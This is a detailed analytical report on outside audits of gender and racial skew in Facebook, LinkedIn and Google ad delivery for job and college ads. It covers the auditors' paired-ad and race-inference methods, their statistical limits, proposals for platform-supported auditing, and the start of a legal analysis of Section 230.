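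### Preferences between employers

Interests are harder to control for than qualifications. Suppose equal numbers of men and women in an audience can drive and want delivery work, but 60% of those who would click on the Domino's ad are men and 60% of those who would click on the Instacart ad are women. A system that accurately predicted clicks would skew delivery by gender even though the men and women were equally qualified.

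Such preferences are plausible because the jobs differ in ways unrelated to ability. Instacart workers can choose when to work, and they often pick the groceries from the shelves as well as deliver them. Pizza delivery is busiest in the evening. A parent who is free only during school hours might be qualified for both jobs but interested only in Instacart.

This is more likely to matter because the team looked for pairs of employers with very different proportions of men and women. Those proportions may differ partly because men and women apply to the employers at different rates. Past discrimination, recruitment through friends and earlier advertising could also cause the difference. The design can show whether Facebook's delivery follows the existing imbalance, but not how much of that imbalance comes from choices applicants would make if they saw both ads.

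Imana and colleagues note that platforms may gain from following such patterns. They write that predictions based on past engagement do not reflect differences in qualifications, and so may be unlawful even if they benefit the business. This legal argument does not depend on men and women having the same tastes. They also acknowledge that they could not test preference-informed fairness, a standard that researchers including Korolova had proposed for cases in which people want different things.

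Corpus and Koenecke cite work by Baumann and colleagues showing that if groups respond to an ad at different rates, forcing equal shares makes the system perform worse, even when its predictions are perfectly accurate.

The LinkedIn trials provide a partial check. They advertised the same employers to people from the same voter records and also sought clicks. If men and women strongly preferred different employers, and LinkedIn's software predicted this well, its delivery should have been skewed too. LinkedIn may have lacked this skew because the preferences were weak, because its users differ from Facebook's, or because its software had learned less about them. According to The Independent, Korolova suggested that LinkedIn might also have been doing better at deliberately suppressing bias. The trials don't show which explanation is right, but they show that a large platform can deliver such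 ads without the strong and consistent skew seen on Facebook.

Someone with access to a platform's own records could test more directly whether qualifications explain the skew. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, developed a test of whether recommendation algorithms give equally qualified candidates equal opportunity, and used it to measure gender bias in two of LinkedIn's algorithms. They designed it to separate an algorithm's bias from inequality in society and from users' biases. A similar test of job ads would compare individual men and women with the same qualifications, without having to find two employers with matching jobs.

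### Other tests of job ads

Several groups have tested job ads in other countries and on other platforms, but without the same control for qualifications. A few months before the 2021 trials, a journalist at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch bought job ads in Europe on Facebook and Google. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports that on Google the most male and most female audiences never differed by more than 20 percentage points and the pattern was inconsistent. In Germany, the ad Google showed most to women was the one for truck drivers. Google required a manual bid for each click, while Facebook set bids automatically, so AlgorithmWatch did not treat the two sets of results as directly comparable.

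Global Witness later ran Facebook ads for real jobs in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. According to Ekklesia, 90.9% of the people who saw the ads for mechanics were men, and 78.6% of those who saw the ads for preschool teachers were women. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist were women.

Training could explain some of the gap for mechanics, but it explains the gap for receptionists much less convincingly. Global Witness compared different occupations rather than similar jobs at different employers, so its figures can't separate the effect of qualifications from other influences on delivery. Its audit adds evidence of skew in more countries but did not repeat the 2021 test.

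*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) applies the paired design to race, using colleges instead of employers.

The 2021 trials may also no longer describe how Facebook delivers job ads, because Meta extended its Variance Reduction System to job ads in 2023. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested that extension by labelling an ad for a hair product as a job ad. Its delivery by race stayed close to what it had been without the correction. They did not test delivery by gender under the job label or rerun the ads for the three pairs of employers, so their results do not establish whether Facebook still shows a Domino's ad to a larger share of men than an Instacart ad.

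## Whether college ads are steered by race

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann adapted their 2021 audit of job ads to study race. They paired colleges that offered similar online degrees but enrolled very different proportions of Black students, then tested whether Facebook delivered the ad for the college with the higher proportion to an audience that was also more heavily Black.

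### Why the auditors turned to education

Meta's correction for housing, job and credit ads did not cover college ads. Advertisers don't have to give college ads the special label required for the others, so the auditors' ads ran without any adjustment. Education is also a large market for Meta, ranking among the top eight categories of advertiser, well ahead of politics, in research the auditors cite.

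The audit relied on a racial difference in enrollment between for-profit and public colleges. According to US Department of Education data from 2022, Black students make up 25% of the student body at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Imana and colleagues also cite evidence that for-profit colleges have marketed disproportionately to racial minorities, and that students at these colleges earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere.

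The auditors expected Facebook's software to have learned from this history. Platforms predict a person's interest partly from how similar users have behaved. If Black users have clicked on for-profit colleges' ads more often than white users, perhaps because those colleges showed them more ads, the software may give the next such ad a higher score for another Black user, even one who has never shown interest in a for-profit college.

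The software may also have more direct signals of race. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group that sued Meta over college ads in February 2025, alleges that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded clicks about students' ethnicity. Even if Meta collected this information, its software may not have used it to deliver college ads.

### Three pairs of colleges

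The auditors began with four-year for-profit colleges whose enrolment leaned towards Black students and four-year public colleges whose enrolment leaned towards white students. They kept those that accepted roughly half or more of their applicants, to reduce the effect of differences in school qualifications, and that offered part-time online degrees, to reduce the effect of distance from campus. Each college also needed at least 5,000 students, an active page on Meta's platform and current ads there, so that the software would have enough data.

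Three for-profit and nine public colleges remained. The auditors ranked the colleges within each group by the size of their racial imbalance, then matched colleges across the two groups by rank.

| For-profit college | Black students | Applicants admitted | Public college | Black students | Applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | 100% | Colorado State University | 7% | 98% |
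| American InterContinental University | 29% | 100% | Fort Hays State University | 2% | 91% |
| Monroe College | 42% | 49% | Arizona State University | 7% | 73% |

Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. As in the 2019 housing test, the auditors inferred race from location and ran every pair again on a mirrored audience. Each ad ran for 24 hours between April 2023 and April 2024, with a budget of $50 and the Traffic objective, which optimizes delivery for clicks.

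The auditors made the first set of ads as neutral as they could. Each ad showed a campus or a logo, with no people, under a headline inviting readers to enrol in an online degree programme. The headlines differed only in the college's name, though each ad linked to that college's website.

### What Facebook did with the ads

In all six runs with neutral ads, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad, and the difference was significant in five. The auditors then repeated the test with ads that the colleges had actually used. Among the ads that pictured people, most from for-profit colleges showed Black faces and most from public colleges showed white faces, so the auditors chose one typical ad for each college. In every pair, the skew was larger than it had been with the neutral ads.

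| Pair | Skew with neutral ads (two runs) | Z | Skew with the colleges' own ads (two runs) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 points | 4.06 and 4.58 | 10 and 11 points | 6.04 and 6.33 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays | 3 and 2 points | 2.07 and 1.32 | 12 and 13 points | 7.32 and 7.43 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 points | 2.67 and 3.05 | 9 and 12 points | 5.53 and 6.77 |

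The auditors had predicted which ad would reach more Black users, so they used a one-sided test, with a threshold of 1.64 instead of 1.96. This choice matters only for the first run of the American InterContinental pair. That result passes both thresholds, but after the auditors' correction for running six tests (Holm's method, which tightens the threshold in steps), it is significant only in the one-sided test. The other four significant results would pass the correction in either test.

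These figures count reach, not impressions, so repeat showings cannot inflate them. The auditors also ran all three pairs on audiences drawn from Florida and North Carolina, using the state to infer race. The results were similar. With neutral ads, the skew was 1 to 5 points and was significant in four of six runs. With the colleges' own ads, it was 7 to 17 points and was significant in all six.

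Facebook reproduced only a small part of the racial difference in enrolment. Strayer's student body is 79% Black and Colorado State's is 7%, a gap of 72 points, while the audiences for their neutral ads differed by 6 or 7 points. The skew was largest for this pair and smallest for American InterContinental and Fort Hays, whose student bodies differ least in racial makeup. Imana and colleagues suggest that the smaller enrolment gap may explain the smaller skew. Three pairs are too few to establish this pattern, and it disappeared when the ads showed people.

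If the pattern holds, ordinary pairs of colleges would show less skew than the audited pairs. The auditors looked for extreme cases, and the Black share of enrolment differs by 27 to 72 percentage points within their pairs, compared with 11 points between the average for-profit college and the average public one.

The colleges' own ads raised the average skew from about 4.5 points to about 11. Imana and colleagues conclude that the platform amplifies cues in the ads, which fits the earlier finding that ads with Black faces reach more Black users. But the auditors ran the two sets of ads on separate audiences, and the colleges' own ads differed in wording as well as pictures, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the faces. The colleges share responsibility for the increase because they chose the pictures. For American InterContinental and Fort Hays, the ads' pictures and wording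 seem to account for most of the skew.

### Colleges that had faced legal scrutiny

In a third experiment, the auditors chose DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, the three largest private universities on a list of colleges that had faced legal action over their marketing or recruitment. They wanted to know whether delivery would still be skewed if such colleges had since changed their practices. They paired these universities with the same three public colleges as before and again used ads from the colleges' own pages.

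DeVry's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. In both runs, the skew was 8 points for this pair and 5 points for Grand Canyon and Fort Hays, and all four results were significant. For Keiser and Arizona State, the skew was 1 point in one run and 2 in the other, and neither result was significant. The Intercept reported that the algorithm showed a bias with each pair of ads. All three pairs did skew in the same direction, but the report overstates the evidence for Keiser, whose two runs together are consistent with anything from no skew to a skew of about 4 points.

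The original version of the paper called all three "historically predatory" for-profit colleges and attributed the list to the Department of Education. The corrected version attributes it to Veterans Education Success, which submitted it to one of the department's advisory committees in 2018, and notes that Keiser has been a non-profit since 2011. So the only pair without significant skew, Keiser's, is also the only one that doesn't compare a for-profit college with a public one.

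DeVry may be the most informative of the three. Its student body is 26% Black, almost exactly the average for for-profit colleges, so it is more representative of the sector than Strayer. In the tests that used the colleges' own ads, the skew was smaller for these three colleges than for the first three. The experiment provides no evidence that Facebook steers ads for colleges with legal troubles more strongly than ads for other for-profit colleges.

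The auditors ran 30 comparisons, including the repeat with two states, and in every one the ad for the private college reached a larger share of Black users. If there were no skew, this would happen about once in a billion times, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, all 30 comparisons drew on the same nine colleges, only three of which were public. If something unusual about Colorado State, Fort Hays or Arizona State made its ads appeal to white users, it would affect every comparison that included that college.

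### Whether the colleges are really alike

Differences in qualifications are less likely to explain the skew in college ads than in job ads. Strayer admitted all its applicants and Colorado State 98%, so choosing viewers by whether they could get in would have made almost no difference between the two audiences. Yet this pair had the largest skew with neutral ads. Admission rates were less closely matched in other pairs. Monroe admitted 49% of applicants and Arizona State 73%, while DeVry admitted 44% and its partner, Colorado State, 98%. Admission rates also depend on who applies, so two colleges with the same rate may still have different expectations of their students.

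Differences in interest are harder to rule out, because the auditors chose colleges with different racial profiles. They acknowledge that this choice may introduce other differences, such as in family or social ties to former students and familiarity with a college's name. Price may differ too, since the auditors did not match the colleges on tuition.

Such ties could skew who sees an ad. Suppose 3,000 of the 15,000 Black voters in an audience know someone who studied at Strayer, and 1,500 of the 15,000 white voters do. If the software finds these people without using race and shows them the ad first, two-thirds of the people who see it will be Black. An auditor who sees only the totals could not tell whether the software had scored people by race.

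Imana and colleagues answer that they chose non-elite colleges and targeted a large random sample of people in states with no particular tie to the colleges. They add that platforms give auditors no special access, which limits what they can control for.

The first part of this answer works for admissions, because a college that admits everyone has no need to favour the children of former students, as some elite colleges do. It works less well for interest in a college, since people may prefer one their relatives attended even if it is easy to get into. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either, because a random sample of Black and white voters reproduces whatever difference in familiarity exists between the two groups. Using voters who live far from a campus should reduce the difference, but online colleges recruit nationally, and the auditors did not measure how well their audience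 knew each college's name.

Attributing the skew to earlier marketing is a different kind of objection, because the auditors were looking for that marketing's effects. If a for-profit college aimed its ads at Black users for years, more of them will have clicked on those ads and will recognise its name. Facebook's prediction that they are more likely to click again may then be accurate. Meta could call that relevance, while the auditors see it as a way for past targeting to continue after the college has stopped, without the college's knowledge. The two sides could agree on how the software works and still disagree about whether this history excuses the skew or makes it objectionable.

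Korolova takes the second view, and told The Intercept that her objection would hold even if the ads simply followed actual enrolment.

The design also cannot separate a college's for-profit status from the race of its students, because the two vary together in the main pairs. Facebook may be sending for-profit colleges' ads to Black users, or it may be sending them ads for any college that many Black students attend. An auditor could test this by pairing a for-profit college with a public college that enrols a similar share of Black students. If the skew disappeared, the cause would be the race of the students. Black users would then probably also see more ads for public colleges with many Black students, which would be a different problem from being steered towards for-profit education.

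The auditors asked Facebook to optimize for clicks in every run. They did not repeat the test with the Reach objective, although they had done so for job ads, so Meta could still attribute some of the skew to the advertiser's request for clicks.

### Why the burden of explanation matters

Outside auditors cannot settle these questions about interest, so it matters who has to. Imana and colleagues tested for disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent. As they describe it, a claimant has to show that the outcome differs significantly by race, and the platform then has to explain the source of the difference and justify it as legally permissible.

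This division of the burden of proof makes sense because only Meta can see the scores behind its ad delivery. If Meta believed that familiarity explained the skew, it could check whether the software gave similar scores for the Strayer ad to Black and white users with the same history of clicks and page visits. The familiarity objection gives reason to doubt that the software responded to race itself, but under this theory Meta would have to prove it.

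A claimant must still identify a specific practice and connect it to the disparity, according to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) in the Equal Rights Center's lawsuit. Paired ads are well suited to showing that connection.

Shifting the burden to Meta does not decide the case, because Meta might have a good justification that it has not yet had to give. The auditors write that they found "racial discrimination", meaning an unequal outcome that calls for justification, which is a broader sense than many readers will expect. They are more careful about the law, writing that Meta "may be liable".

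### When the group shown more ads is the one harmed

The auditors and the Equal Rights Center regard many for-profit colleges as a bad deal, so they think Black users are the ones harmed when Facebook shows Strayer's ad mainly to Black users. With job ads, the harm falls on people who don't see the ad, such as a woman who loses the chance to apply.

The Equal Rights Center's complaint alleges that Black users receive less information about public colleges and are shown ads for for-profit colleges instead. It alleges that these for-profit colleges often charge high fees for a weaker education, and that their students borrow more and graduate less often. Students filed nearly 24,000 federal fraud complaints against for-profit colleges between the start of 2017 and March 2019. The Center also alleges that, apart from any financial harm, the steering stigmatises Black users as less able and less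 deserving of a good education.

The complaint gives exact percentages for one neutral run, which match the second run for Strayer and Colorado State. Combined with the audience sizes in the paper, they imply these numbers of people:

| | Saw the Strayer ad | Saw the Colorado State ad |
|---|---|---|
| Black users | 985 | 900 |
| White users | 832 | 1,026 |

If both ads had reached the same racial mix, about 70 more Black users would have seen the Colorado State ad and about 70 fewer would have seen Strayer's. The complaint's claim that Meta denies Black users access to information about public colleges is too strong for this run, since 900 Black users saw the public college's ad. The imbalance is clearer when the ads use the colleges' own pictures. In one such run, American InterContinental's ad reached 1,005 Black users and 830 white users, while Fort Hays' ad reached 750 Black users and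 1,011 white users.

The audit also can't show which of the two harms is larger. Facebook could produce a 7-point skew by sending the for-profit ad to unusually many Black users or by sending the public college's ad to unusually few. The college audit lacked a baseline like the unrelated ad in the 2019 housing test.

The audit also doesn't measure whether people who see the ads go on to enrol, and most people who see a college ad never do. Imana and colleagues cite a median marketing cost of more than $4,000 for each student a for-profit college recruits, so $50 of advertising would have about a 1 in 80 chance of recruiting one. Meta raised a similar point in court, objecting that the complaint contained "zero factual allegations about how many Black users in the District" had received such ads, let alone enrolled and been harmed as a result. Average outcomes also don't show how a particular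 student would fare, since a part-time online degree from a for-profit college may suit some people well.

Even small differences would add up for a Black user who sees many college ads over several years, if the differences always point the same way. According to Brody, whose team developed the lawsuit, Meta argues that any discrepancies will even out at scale. That would be true if some for-profit colleges' ads leaned towards Black users and others towards white users. But none leaned towards white users in the audit's 24 comparisons of for-profit colleges chosen for their enrolment, or in the four involving DeVry and Grand Canyon.

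The remedy is also less clear because the harm comes from seeing the ad, rather than from missing it as is usual. Equal delivery of a job ad gives more people a chance at the job. Equal delivery of the Strayer ad would move about 70 views from Black users to white users without reducing the total. If the college is a bad choice for most who enrol, this would spread the harm more evenly without preventing any of it. Equal delivery of the Colorado State ad would have a clearer benefit, because more Black users would learn of a public alternative.

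## Whether outsiders can measure race and gender reliably

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad and in which regions, but not their race. The racial figures in the housing and college audits are therefore indirect estimates, as are the gender figures for LinkedIn, which reports neither race nor gender. A flaw in the estimation method could hide a real skew or produce one that the platform didn't cause.

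### Reading race from location

North Carolina's voter records are public and include each voter's name, address and race. Ali and colleagues obtained about 7.6 million of them for their 2019 audit. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the state into two sets of regions, called East and West here.
2. Upload a list of Black voters from the East and an equal number of white voters from the West.
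3. Run the ads, and ask Facebook how many people each ad reached in each region.
4. Count every viewer in the East as Black and every viewer in the West as white.
5. Repeat with new lists, taking white voters from the East and Black voters from the West, and add up the results.

In an invented example, one ad reaches 1,000 people in each run:

| | Viewers in the East | Viewers in the West | Apparent Black share |
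|---|---|---|---|
| First run (Black voters in the East) | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Second run (Black voters in the West) | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Over both runs, 1,100 of the 2,000 viewers were Black, or 55%. The ad also reached 1,100 people in the East, so it leaned 5 points towards Black users and 5 points towards the East. The two effects added up to give 60% in the first run and cancelled out to give 50% in the second, so an auditor who stopped after one run would have reported the wrong share. The partner ad goes through the same steps. If its Black share is 48%, the skew is 7 points.

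The swap removes only the effect of region. Black and white voters may still differ in income or age, so the method can show who saw an ad but not why.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Facebook may match white voters on a list to accounts at a higher rate than Black voters. Like any other imbalance in the eligible audience, this affects both ads equally and cancels out when the auditor subtracts one ad's share of Black viewers from the other's.

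Voter records don't always show where people are now. In the 2019 audit, about 10% of delivery went to people outside the chosen regions, who may have been travelling or have moved. The researchers could not tell these viewers' race, so they left them out. Their share stayed fairly steady across ads, so most of this error should also cancel when two ads are compared. For the audit to measure a 5-point skew where none existed, the excluded tenth would have to be about 73% Black for one ad and 27% Black for the other.

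Voters who moved from one set of regions to the other are still counted, but under the wrong race. If 5% of each group had moved this way, a true skew of 20 points would appear as 18. This error does not cancel out. It shrinks an existing skew but would not normally create one, unless the two ads differed in how much they appealed to people who move.

LinkedIn's reports leave out many more viewers. For their 2021 job audit, Imana and colleagues used the same method with counties in place of regions and gender in place of race. LinkedIn withholds a county's figure if the ad had two or fewer views there. For the one audience with published counts, LinkedIn gave no county for between 31% and 44% of each ad's views, so the team could not assign those views a gender. The team argues that these gaps do not seriously distort the results if men and women are spread evenly across the state's counties.

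The gaps were similar within each pair (such as 41% for the Domino's ad and 44% for Instacart's), which limits how much they distort the comparison. They still reduce precision, since losing 43% of a sample makes the margin of error about a third wider. A cutoff like LinkedIn's can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose an ad averages four views in each of the men's counties and three in each of the women's. The women's counties will fall below the cutoff more often, so if views are scattered at random, LinkedIn will withhold about 20% of the women's views and 9% of the men's, and a male share of 57% will look like 60%. Because this error makes skew look larger, it can't explain why the LinkedIn trials found so little skew.

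The cutoff does not explain all the missing views either. North Carolina has 100 counties, so withholding counts of one or two can hide at most 200 views, but the Domino's ad was missing 332. LinkedIn may have applied the cutoff to smaller batches, or it may not have known where some viewers were.

The team also gave LinkedIn only first and last names. A man on the list could match a namesake in a county reserved for women, and the audit would then count the namesake as a woman. These mismatches make a real skew look smaller, and only LinkedIn could find out how common they were.

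Facebook's gender figures have neither problem, because Facebook reports what users themselves entered. Ali and colleagues found that at most 1% of viewers had no recorded gender, so the missing data could change an ad's share of women by no more than about one percentage point. They don't know whether that 1% includes people who chose a custom gender instead of male or female.

Subtraction cannot correct for people whom the method leaves out. Ali and colleagues used only voters recorded as Black or white, who make up 93% of North Carolina's voter file, so they would not have detected a skew against Asian American users. They also missed people who are not registered to vote and voters without a matching account. On LinkedIn, about 88% of the names had no match.

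### Corrections to the 2019 audit

Ali and colleagues revised their paper several times. In the first version, from April 2019, they reported that 40% to 50% of ad delivery was outside the chosen regions. They corrected this to about 10% in the second version.

With 45% of viewers missing, a 6-point gap in racial make-up between the two ads' missing viewers would be enough to create a 5-point skew in the race figures. With 10% missing, the gap would have to be 45 points.

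In the same revision, Ali and colleagues added the word "Estimated" to the labels on their race charts at Facebook's request. This was reasonable, since the figures are estimates, and the numbers did not change.

A later version of the paper corrected the confidence intervals after a reader, Martin Goodson, pointed out errors. The original formula works badly for small or lopsided audiences. If 19 of 20 viewers are men, it gives a 99% interval for the share of men that runs from 82% to an impossible 108%. The replacement gives 68% to 99%. Some of the original intervals for the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads had also run below zero. The researchers report that the change affects none of their conclusions, which is plausible because the main gaps were large.

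### Inferring race from names and addresses

Only a few US states publish voters' race, so auditors working elsewhere have to estimate it. Imana and colleagues (2025) examined how estimating race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) affects paired-ad audits. Researchers have used BISG to look for racial disparities in lending and tax audits, and Meta uses it too.

BISG estimates a person's race from their surname and place of residence. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose 2% of the region's Black residents live in a particular neighbourhood, compared with 0.5% of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.3 for white. The probability that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. An auditor who needs a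 list of Black users then sets a cutoff, such as 50%, and includes everyone above it.

Imana and colleagues checked BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. With a cutoff of 50%, half of the people it labelled Black were Black and 47% were white. The white label was more reliable, since 82% of the people who received it were white and 14% were Black. Raising the cutoff to 70% reduced the proportion of white people among those labelled Black to 38%. But a higher cutoff excludes people whose names and addresses don't strongly indicate their race, so the auditor needs more names to build an audience of the same size.

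Errors this large can hide a real skew. In the researchers' model, the platform shows a neutral ad to a fraction *R* of everyone in the audience. It shows a skewed ad to a fraction *R* × *S* of Black users and *R* × (2 − *S*) of everyone else, so *S* = 1 means no skew. The table applies their error rates to an audience of 30,000, with *R* at 6.5% and *S* at 0.87:

| | Lists built from recorded race | Lists built with BISG |
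|---|---|---|
| Skewed ad: viewers from the Black and white lists | 848 and 1,102 | 976 and 1,065 |
| Neutral ad: viewers from the Black and white lists | 975 and 975 | 975 and 975 |
| Skew | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Z | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Half the people on the BISG list of Black users are not Black, so software that favours white users favours many people on both lists. About two-thirds of the measured skew disappears, and Z falls below the one-sided threshold of 1.64. The 2024 college audit used audiences of this size and found skews of at most 7 points with its neutral ads. If it had needed BISG, it would probably have found nothing significant. The 2025 simulations indicate that inference errors can hide skews of roughly 4 to 13 points when the audience has only 10,000 people.

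The researchers' proof that inference errors can only shrink a skew assumes that the software responds to users' true race, or to behaviour that closely follows it. But BISG relies on addresses, and Meta's models also use location, so errors can enlarge a skew. Suppose an audience is split evenly between Northside, which is 70% Black, and Southside, which is 30% Black, and BISG labels everyone in Northside Black and everyone in Southside white. If one ad reaches twice as many people in Northside as in Southside, its audience will appear 67% Black when it is really 57% Black. Against a partner ad that reaches both neighbourhoods equally, the auditor would measure a skew of 17 points instead of 7.

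Imana and colleagues leave such links between the software and the inference errors to future work. They also cite a study of Uber users by Rieke and colleagues in which inferred race sometimes understated and sometimes overstated a disparity, but could still help show its direction.

### Correcting for the errors

The 2025 paper also proposes a correction, which works backwards from the platform's totals. The auditor first measures BISG's error rates on people whose race is on record. The two totals for the skewed ad then give two equations with two unknowns. In the example above, they are:

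976 = 15,000 × *R* × [0.497*S* + 0.503(2 − *S*)]

1,065 = 15,000 × *R* × [0.144*S* + 0.856(2 − *S*)]

The first equation describes the list of 15,000 people whom BISG labelled Black, of whom 49.7% are Black. The second describes the list labelled white, of whom 14.4% are Black. Solving them gives *R* = 6.5% and *S* = 0.87, the values used to create the example. The auditor can then estimate how many Black and white people saw each ad and run the Z-test on those numbers, which raises Z from 1.4 to about 3.7 in this example.

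Imana and colleagues tested the correction on simulated ads, not live ones, and it detected skews that the uncorrected test had missed. But the rise in Z overstates the evidence. If the platform treated two ads identically, chance alone would still produce a gap of 2.2 points or more in the expected direction about one time in twelve. The correction starts from the same totals whether a 2.2-point gap is real or due to chance, so it would raise Z to 3.7 in either case. It enlarges random error along with the skew, and the Z-test formula doesn't account for that.

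The researchers acknowledge that their method models only the average error, not its variation. The correction should therefore help auditors estimate the size of a skew they have already established. Using a larger audience or a higher cutoff is a safer way to establish that a skew exists.

### Viewers without a label

Google labels the people who see an ad as male, female or unknown, based on their settings and browsing. Outside studies disagree about how accurate such labels are. People who search without logging in, or who leave few traces online, are more likely to be labeled unknown. Corpus and Koenecke cite evidence that people with low incomes and non-binary people are overrepresented in the unknown group, so an audit that leaves it out may miss some of the people most at risk of exclusion.

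Corpus and Koenecke encountered this problem in a live campaign. A US state agency was buying Google search ads for a website that offers advice and grants to small business owners, and it wanted the ads to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, a contractor ran two versions of the campaign, each with an average budget of $65 a day. The first was optimised for clicks and the second for conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links within the website. Men accounted for 55.0% of views by people of known gender in the first version and 48.6% in the second.

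Corpus and Koenecke call any departure from 50% skew. They had no paired ad with different content, so the 55% could partly reflect who searches for business terms. The comparison between the two versions is more informative because their settings differed only in the objective. The gap of about 6 points suggests that choosing clicks as the objective brought in more men, and men did click more often than women in that version.

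These percentages leave out the unknown users. If 20% of views came from unknown users and men accounted for 55% of the rest, the true male share could be from 44% to 64%. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possibilities. Their estimates changed little if the unknown users resembled the others, but the male share rose if most of them were men. A paired audit on Google would face the same uncertainty if one ad attracted more unknown users than the other, or a different mix of them.

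The agency then tried to correct the imbalance. Job, housing and credit advertisers may not target by gender, but this campaign could. Simply splitting the budget between a campaign for women and one for men would have excluded users of unknown gender, because Google doesn't let advertisers target them separately. For six weeks in early 2025, Corpus and Koenecke therefore ran one campaign for women and one for men, each with half the budget, and alternated which one also included the unknown users.

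| Men's share of views with a known gender | Original campaign | Campaigns for one gender only | Campaigns that added unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Maximising conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Including unknown users was cheaper than targeting one gender at a time, but it barely changed the balance in the clicks version. The drop of 0.3 points is well within the margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the evidence that this approach reduced skew is weak. The original campaign also ran in a different season, when different people may have been searching. Targeting one gender at a time worked better for clicks but pushed the conversions version too far towards men. Women cost more to reach, so equal budgets bought fewer views from women than from men.

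### Generalising from a few ads

Even with perfect labels, the test would have statistical limits. The Z-test treats the two audiences as separate samples, but one person can see both ads. This overlap is unlikely to produce false positives, because people who appear in both audiences make the two more alike, which makes the test slightly too cautious.

Running a pair of ads again helps rule out chance, but the platform may have learned from the first run who responds. In the 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues generally avoided this by using a fresh audience for each run. The 2019 team could not do so for race because North Carolina has too few voters to make many large, separate lists, so all the ads in each race experiment had to share an audience.

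Repeating a trial with the same pair of employers doesn't show whether ads for other jobs are skewed. The nine trials on Facebook in 2021 covered only three pairs of employers. Even if the team had picked those pairs at random and found all three skewed, it could have concluded with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of such pairs were skewed, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that at least 90% were skewed, an auditor would need to test 29 randomly chosen pairs and find skew in all of them.

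The auditors did not choose the pairs at random either. They paired employers with very different proportions of men and women, so skew may be less common among ordinary pairs. Imana and colleagues add that optimisation may differ between kinds of job. It might, for example, be stronger for scarce or well-paid work.

Cost is one reason for the small number of ads. The 2019 audit cost more than $8,500, and the 2021 audit cost nearly $5,000 and took several months to prepare. A related study of political ads cost up to $13,000. But at $50 an ad, one trial of each of 29 pairs would cost $2,900, so price is not the only obstacle. The 2021 team also struggled to find jobs with a documented gender imbalance that they could advertise to their audience. They note that private datasets contain figures on gender imbalance, so a researcher or regulator with access to them could test a much wider range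 of jobs.

### Audits with the platform's help

A platform could remove many of these obstacles by giving auditors better data, but detailed figures can expose individual users. LinkedIn tries to prevent this with cutoffs, but Imana and colleagues found that withholding small counties distorted the audit's statistics. LinkedIn also refuses to give the size of any audience under 300, but the team got around this by requesting the sizes of two larger audiences and subtracting one from the other.

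They recommend differential privacy instead, in which the platform adds enough random noise to each figure it publishes that nobody can confidently tell whether a particular person is included. Suppose LinkedIn had published the numbers of men and women who saw an ad, each with a typical error of 14 people. The noise would shift the share of women by about 2 points for an ad with about 470 viewers, roughly as much as sampling error does, but by only 0.2 points for an ad with 5,000 viewers. The platform would also have to limit repeated requests, since averaging many noisy answers to the same question would reveal the true one.

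In 2021 the team also discussed cooperative audits, in which the platform knows about the audit and gives the auditor special access under rules that protect the auditor's independence. One danger is that advertisers could pose as auditors to learn about their competitors. The team thought platforms might not agree to such changes unless the law required them.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann developed the idea into a proposal for "platform-supported auditing" in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023). Approved researchers would get limited access to the software that estimates how relevant an ad or post is to each user. An auditor would submit an ad and an audience, and the platform would score the ad for everyone in that audience. The auditor would receive a summary of the scores with noise added, but would not see individual scores or the code that produced them.

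Such access would settle some questions that paired ads leave open. Auditors could compare the scores directly, without having to separate out the effects of rival bids and of who was online. They could also test hundreds of real employers' ads without paying to show them, which would give a much better idea of how common skew is. If the audience included people with known qualifications, auditors could check whether equally qualified men and women received similar scores for the same job.

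It would not show whether a high score reflected what a person wanted or only what earlier ads had led similar people to click on. Auditors would still need to know or infer the race of the people in the audience. And because the platform would know which requests came from auditors, someone would have to verify that it answered them with the same software it used to choose ads for users.

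## Who is legally responsible for skewed delivery

Suppose an employer asks Facebook to show a job ad to every adult in a city, and most of the people who see it are men. A woman who missed the vacancy could try to sue the employer or Meta. The employer excluded nobody and wrote nothing discriminatory. Meta chose the viewers, but its lawyers will argue that Section 230 protects it because it was only distributing another company's ad. The main US rulings on this dispute came early in the lawsuits, before either side had to prove its case. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have found that Meta discriminated.

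Who can be sued also depends on the statute. The Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory ads covers anyone who publishes them or causes their publication. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, so someone suing Meta over a job ad would first have to persuade a court that an advertising platform counts as one of these. The two private lawsuits that have tested ad delivery most directly rely instead on local laws against discrimination by businesses, which cover Meta more easily.

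### What Section 230 protects

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia applied a three-part test for Section 230 protection that federal judges set out in 2009. The law protects a company if it provides an interactive computer service, if the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and if someone else provided the information at issue. Facebook clearly meets the first condition, so the dispute is about the other two.

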